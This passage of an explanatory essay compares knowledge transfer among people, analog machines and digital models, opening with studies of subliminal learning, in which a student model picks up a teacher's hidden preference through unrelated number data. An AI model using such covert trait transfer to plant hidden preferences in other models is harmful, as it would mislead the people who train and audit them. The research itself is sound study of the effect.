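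In language models, the effect is much more fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026) varied the rank of the LoRA correction, which is the width of its two narrow matrices. In a model with 7 billion weights, the share of answers naming a wolf as a favorite animal was 8.9% before training. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, the share was 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. With full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights freely, the effect disappeared.

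Whether the trait appeared depended on the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) as well as on the student's weights. One student, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, named the wolf 98% of the time with that prompt but less than 1% of the time with a prompt that called it Qwen.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no effect from full fine-tuning, in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Optimizers such as Adam produced the effect, but plain gradient descent didn't, even when the student matched the training data about equally well. This makes the theorem a less convincing explanation, because it describes plain gradient descent. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives the direction of a step but not its size, so the pull may be too weak to notice. But something about LoRA and Adam must make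 the pull much stronger in language models, and the theorem doesn't explain what.

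## Transfer per second between people, analog machines and digital models

Hinton's comparison between people and copies is about speed, which depends on how quickly examples arrive as well as on how much each can carry:

bits per second = bits per example × examples per second

*Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* gives Shannon's definition of a channel's transfer rate, which is the information its output carries about its input, divided by the time in seconds. The channel's capacity is the highest rate it can reach. The paper also reports that people who identify a random stimulus from a known set average about 2.5 bits per judgment, enough to tell about six alternatives apart. Two such judgments a second make 5 bits per second, and four make 10. A teacher model that gives one hard target a second from a vocabulary of 128,000 can transfer at most 17 bits per second,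 or 17 million bits per second if it gives a million targets a second.

### How fast people pass on information

The linguist Christophe Coupé and three colleagues applied this formula to speech in 2019. The 17 languages they studied carry between 5 and 8 bits per syllable, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a release from the French national research center (CNRS). Multiplying this figure by each language's speech rate gives about 39 bits per second in every language. A language with 5 bits per syllable needs about 7.8 syllables a second to reach that rate, and one with 8 bits needs about 4.9.

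Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that 39 bits per second is too high because it includes much of the redundancy of language, as the original study acknowledges. A reader who uses context to guess the next character of English has about 1 bit of uncertainty. At five characters per word, a narrator who speaks 160 words a minute therefore transfers about 13 bits per second, and an expert typist who types 120 words a minute transfers 10.

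They found similar rates in tasks that don't involve language. For example, a deck of cards can be in any of about 2²²⁶ orders, so memorizing the order takes about 226 bits.

| Activity | Bits | Seconds | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 1,467 | 300 | 4.9 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's Cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 | 5.5 | 11.8 |
| Memorizing the order of a deck of cards | 226 | 12.74 | 17.7 |

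These are performances by champions. A few everyday tasks have higher estimates, such as 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, but Zheng and Meister conclude that about 10 is typical of human behavior.

Hinton's figures fit these measurements well. At 160 words a minute, the 18-word sentence about bread takes 6.75 seconds to say and carries 90 bits, close to his estimate of 100. At 39 bits per second, it would carry about 260. His "ten bits per second with luck" is a little low for speech, since 100 bits in 6.75 seconds is about 15 bits per second, but his rate for people is right to within a factor of about four.

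The figure of 10 bits per second includes only differences that matter to the task. In typing, it includes which key is pressed but not whether the key is held down for 91 or 92 milliseconds, because that doesn't change the text. The figure is therefore much closer to a measure of new information than of payload.

### Which limits a machine would share

Analog hardware doesn't explain why people transfer information slowly. By Zheng and Meister's estimates, a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as a whole person. The optic nerve has a million fibers and can carry up to 100 million bits per second, and the light-sensitive cones in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion.

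The eye reaches these rates by working in parallel, whereas people think about one thing at a time. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, and a guest at a party can follow only one conversation. Zheng and Meister found no convincing explanation for this bottleneck. A shortage of neurons seems unlikely to be the cause, because a realistic simulation of a decision circuit needs only 2,000. One possible explanation is that human thought inherited its design from the first nervous systems, which steered an animal that was in one place and could make only one movement at a time.

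The body may also set the brain's pace. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that brain rhythms have similar frequencies across mammals, although brain volumes differ by a factor of several thousand. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that this is because muscle proteins are much the same in all mammals, so commands from the brain have to arrive within similar windows of time. A brain that developed around such a body may not produce intentions fast enough to need a better outlet.

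Brain implants would test this idea, and Zheng and Meister predict that even a very good one would let a person communicate at about 10 bits per second, no faster than talking on a telephone. Jiang is less certain. All existing measurements come from people with ordinary bodies, so a faster internal stream remains possible, and software that predicts the user's next words could already raise the rate somewhat.

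A speaker has to use muscles, follow a single train of thought and settle on one word at a time. An analog machine has none of these limits. Engineers can connect a wire to each of its output units and read all its probabilities at once. They can also record its answers and give them to any number of students, as people do when they lecture or write books. This increases the number of learners but not the speed at which each one learns.

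### A device that gives 10,000 answers a second

Suppose an analog language model can't be copied but emits 10,000 soft targets a second, each taking 300 bits. Anshumann and colleagues found that targets of about that size worked as well as full probabilities in their experiments. The table compares this model with the narrator, counting each word as one token.

| | Narrator | Analog device | Ratio |
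|---|---|---|---|
| Examples per second | 2.7 | 10,000 | 3,750 |
| Bits per example | 5 | 300 | 60 |
| Bits per second | 13 | 3 million | 225,000 |

Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who took in information at the human limit for 100 years without sleeping would acquire about 30 billion bits. The device sends that many in under three hours. It would need about four days to send a trillion bits, the amount Hinton gives in the CEOInterviews excerpt for one exchange between digital copies.

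The ratio of 225,000 favors the device, because its 300 bits are a payload, while the narrator's 5 are an estimate of surprise. If each soft target gave the student only as much information as an ordinary token, about 3 bits, the device would still transfer 30,000 bits per second, or 2,250 times as many as the narrator, even though it can teach only by imitation. The true ratio could be higher than 2,250, since soft targets are less noisy than single sampled tokens.

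However, bits per second are a bad guide to how long the lessons would take. A student the size of Covenant-72B can store roughly 145 billion bits, which the device could send in 13 hours. But at the 20 tokens per weight that Busbridge and colleagues often used, the full course of almost 1.5 trillion tokens would take 4.6 years. A blank digital machine could download the finished weights in about 20 minutes at a billion bits per second.

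A faster teacher giving a million answers a second could finish the same course in 17 days, if the student could keep up. The slowest of the teacher, the connection and the student limits the speed of transfer. With analog machines, the slowest could well be the student, if Hinton is right that they have no learning procedure as good as backpropagation.

### Why each student has to do its own learning

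The analog device still can't add another machine's weight changes to its own. Suppose a machine's answer is the sum of the currents through two components, and turning either one up by 1 raises its current by 1. The machine learns to raise its answer by 1 by turning the first component up by 2 and the second down by 1. In another machine of the same design, the second component happens to be three times as sensitive, so the same changes add 2 and subtract 3, and the answer falls by 1.

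The second machine can still learn from the first one's answer by comparing that answer with its own, nudging each component a little, and keeping the changes that reduce the difference. This works even if nobody has measured how sensitive the components are. But the machine has to repeat the process for every lesson, because the corrections another machine works out depend on that machine's parts.

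The cost of this grows with the size of the group. When 20 digital copies each learn something different, each copy gets the other 19 lessons by adding updates, which takes almost no computation compared with training. Each of 20 analog machines has to study the other 19 lessons itself. How much the group gains depends on how much easier it is to learn something from a teacher than to discover it. Suppose each of R machines makes one discovery in a day, and learning another machine's discovery takes a fraction *c* of a day. Each machine then has all R discoveries after 1 + (R − 1)*c* days, instead of the R days it would need alone:

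speed-up = R / (1 + (R − 1)*c*)

| Time to learn a discovery, compared with making it | 20 machines | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| The same (*c* = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| One-tenth | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| One-hundredth | 16.8 | 91 |
| None (*c* = 0) | 20 | 1,000 |

Digital averaging is close to the bottom row if the copies don't drift apart and the connection is fast. For analog machines, the speed-up can never exceed 1/*c*, however many join. The formula leaves out the time teachers spend answering, so the real gain would be somewhat smaller.

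The value of *c* depends on the kind of lesson. For a math strategy first found by reinforcement learning, the 50- to 100-fold saving that Thinking Machines Lab measured puts *c* between 0.01 and 0.02, so analog machines that learned by trial and error could gain a lot from teaching each other. For reading, *c* is closer to 1, because a text is not much easier to learn from after another machine has read it. Dividing a library among analog machines would therefore save little time if all of them had to know all of it.

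People are in the same position as the analog machines. A student can learn in a year some mathematics that took centuries to develop, so *c* can be very small for people too, but each student has to spend that year learning it.

### Whether approximate copies would be enough

In the example with two components, an engineer who measured the second machine could get around the problem by dividing the second part of the update by three. The changes would then be +2 and −1/3, and the answer would rise by 1, as it did in the first machine. If every irregularity were a fixed number like this, one measurement per component would make updates usable on any machine. A machine with a trillion weights would need a trillion measurements, but engineers would have to make them only once.

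Real irregularities may not be so simple. A component's behavior can drift with temperature and age, and it can depend on what neighboring components are doing. Engineers would then have to measure each machine repeatedly and would need a detailed model of it. To avoid this, Hinton calls in the MIT abstract for a learning algorithm that can exploit the hardware's analog properties "without having a good model of those properties". Precise calibration could also use up part of the savings that make analog hardware attractive.

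Another reply to Hinton is that an exact copy is impossible but also unnecessary. Engineers could read out one machine's weights as accurately as they can and write them to a second machine, which would transfer most of the knowledge. They could then correct the errors by distillation, training the second machine on the first one's outputs until the remaining differences were small.

Both sides agree that the copy alone would behave differently, but they disagree about how much repair it would need. Allen-Zhu and Li's tests on digital networks give a rough indication. Rounding the weights to 4 bits did harm, but rounding them to 8 bits did not. With evenly spaced values, 8-bit rounding shifts a weight by at most about 0.2% of its range, and 4-bit rounding by at most about 3%. A copy with errors as small as those from 8-bit rounding might need hardly any repair, while one with errors as large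 as those from 4-bit rounding might need a lot. But those networks had never learned to depend on the quirks of a particular chip, so an analog network could be more sensitive to the same errors.

If the method worked, it would help more with teaching than with pooling. A new machine could start from an approximate copy and skip most of the 4.6 years of lessons. Two machines that had learned different things couldn't pool their knowledge this way, because copying one's weights over the other's would erase what the other had learned. They could stay in close contact and imitate each other a little at a time, so that neither had much to correct, but each would still have to train on the other's lessons.

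Efficient machines may not have to be mortal. Current chips use a lot of energy to move data between memory and processor, and a chip that computes inside its memory avoids most of this movement. Such a chip might save much of the energy Hinton has in mind while keeping its errors small enough for weights to transfer. Its builders would have a reason to give up copying weights only if tolerating larger errors made the hardware much cheaper.
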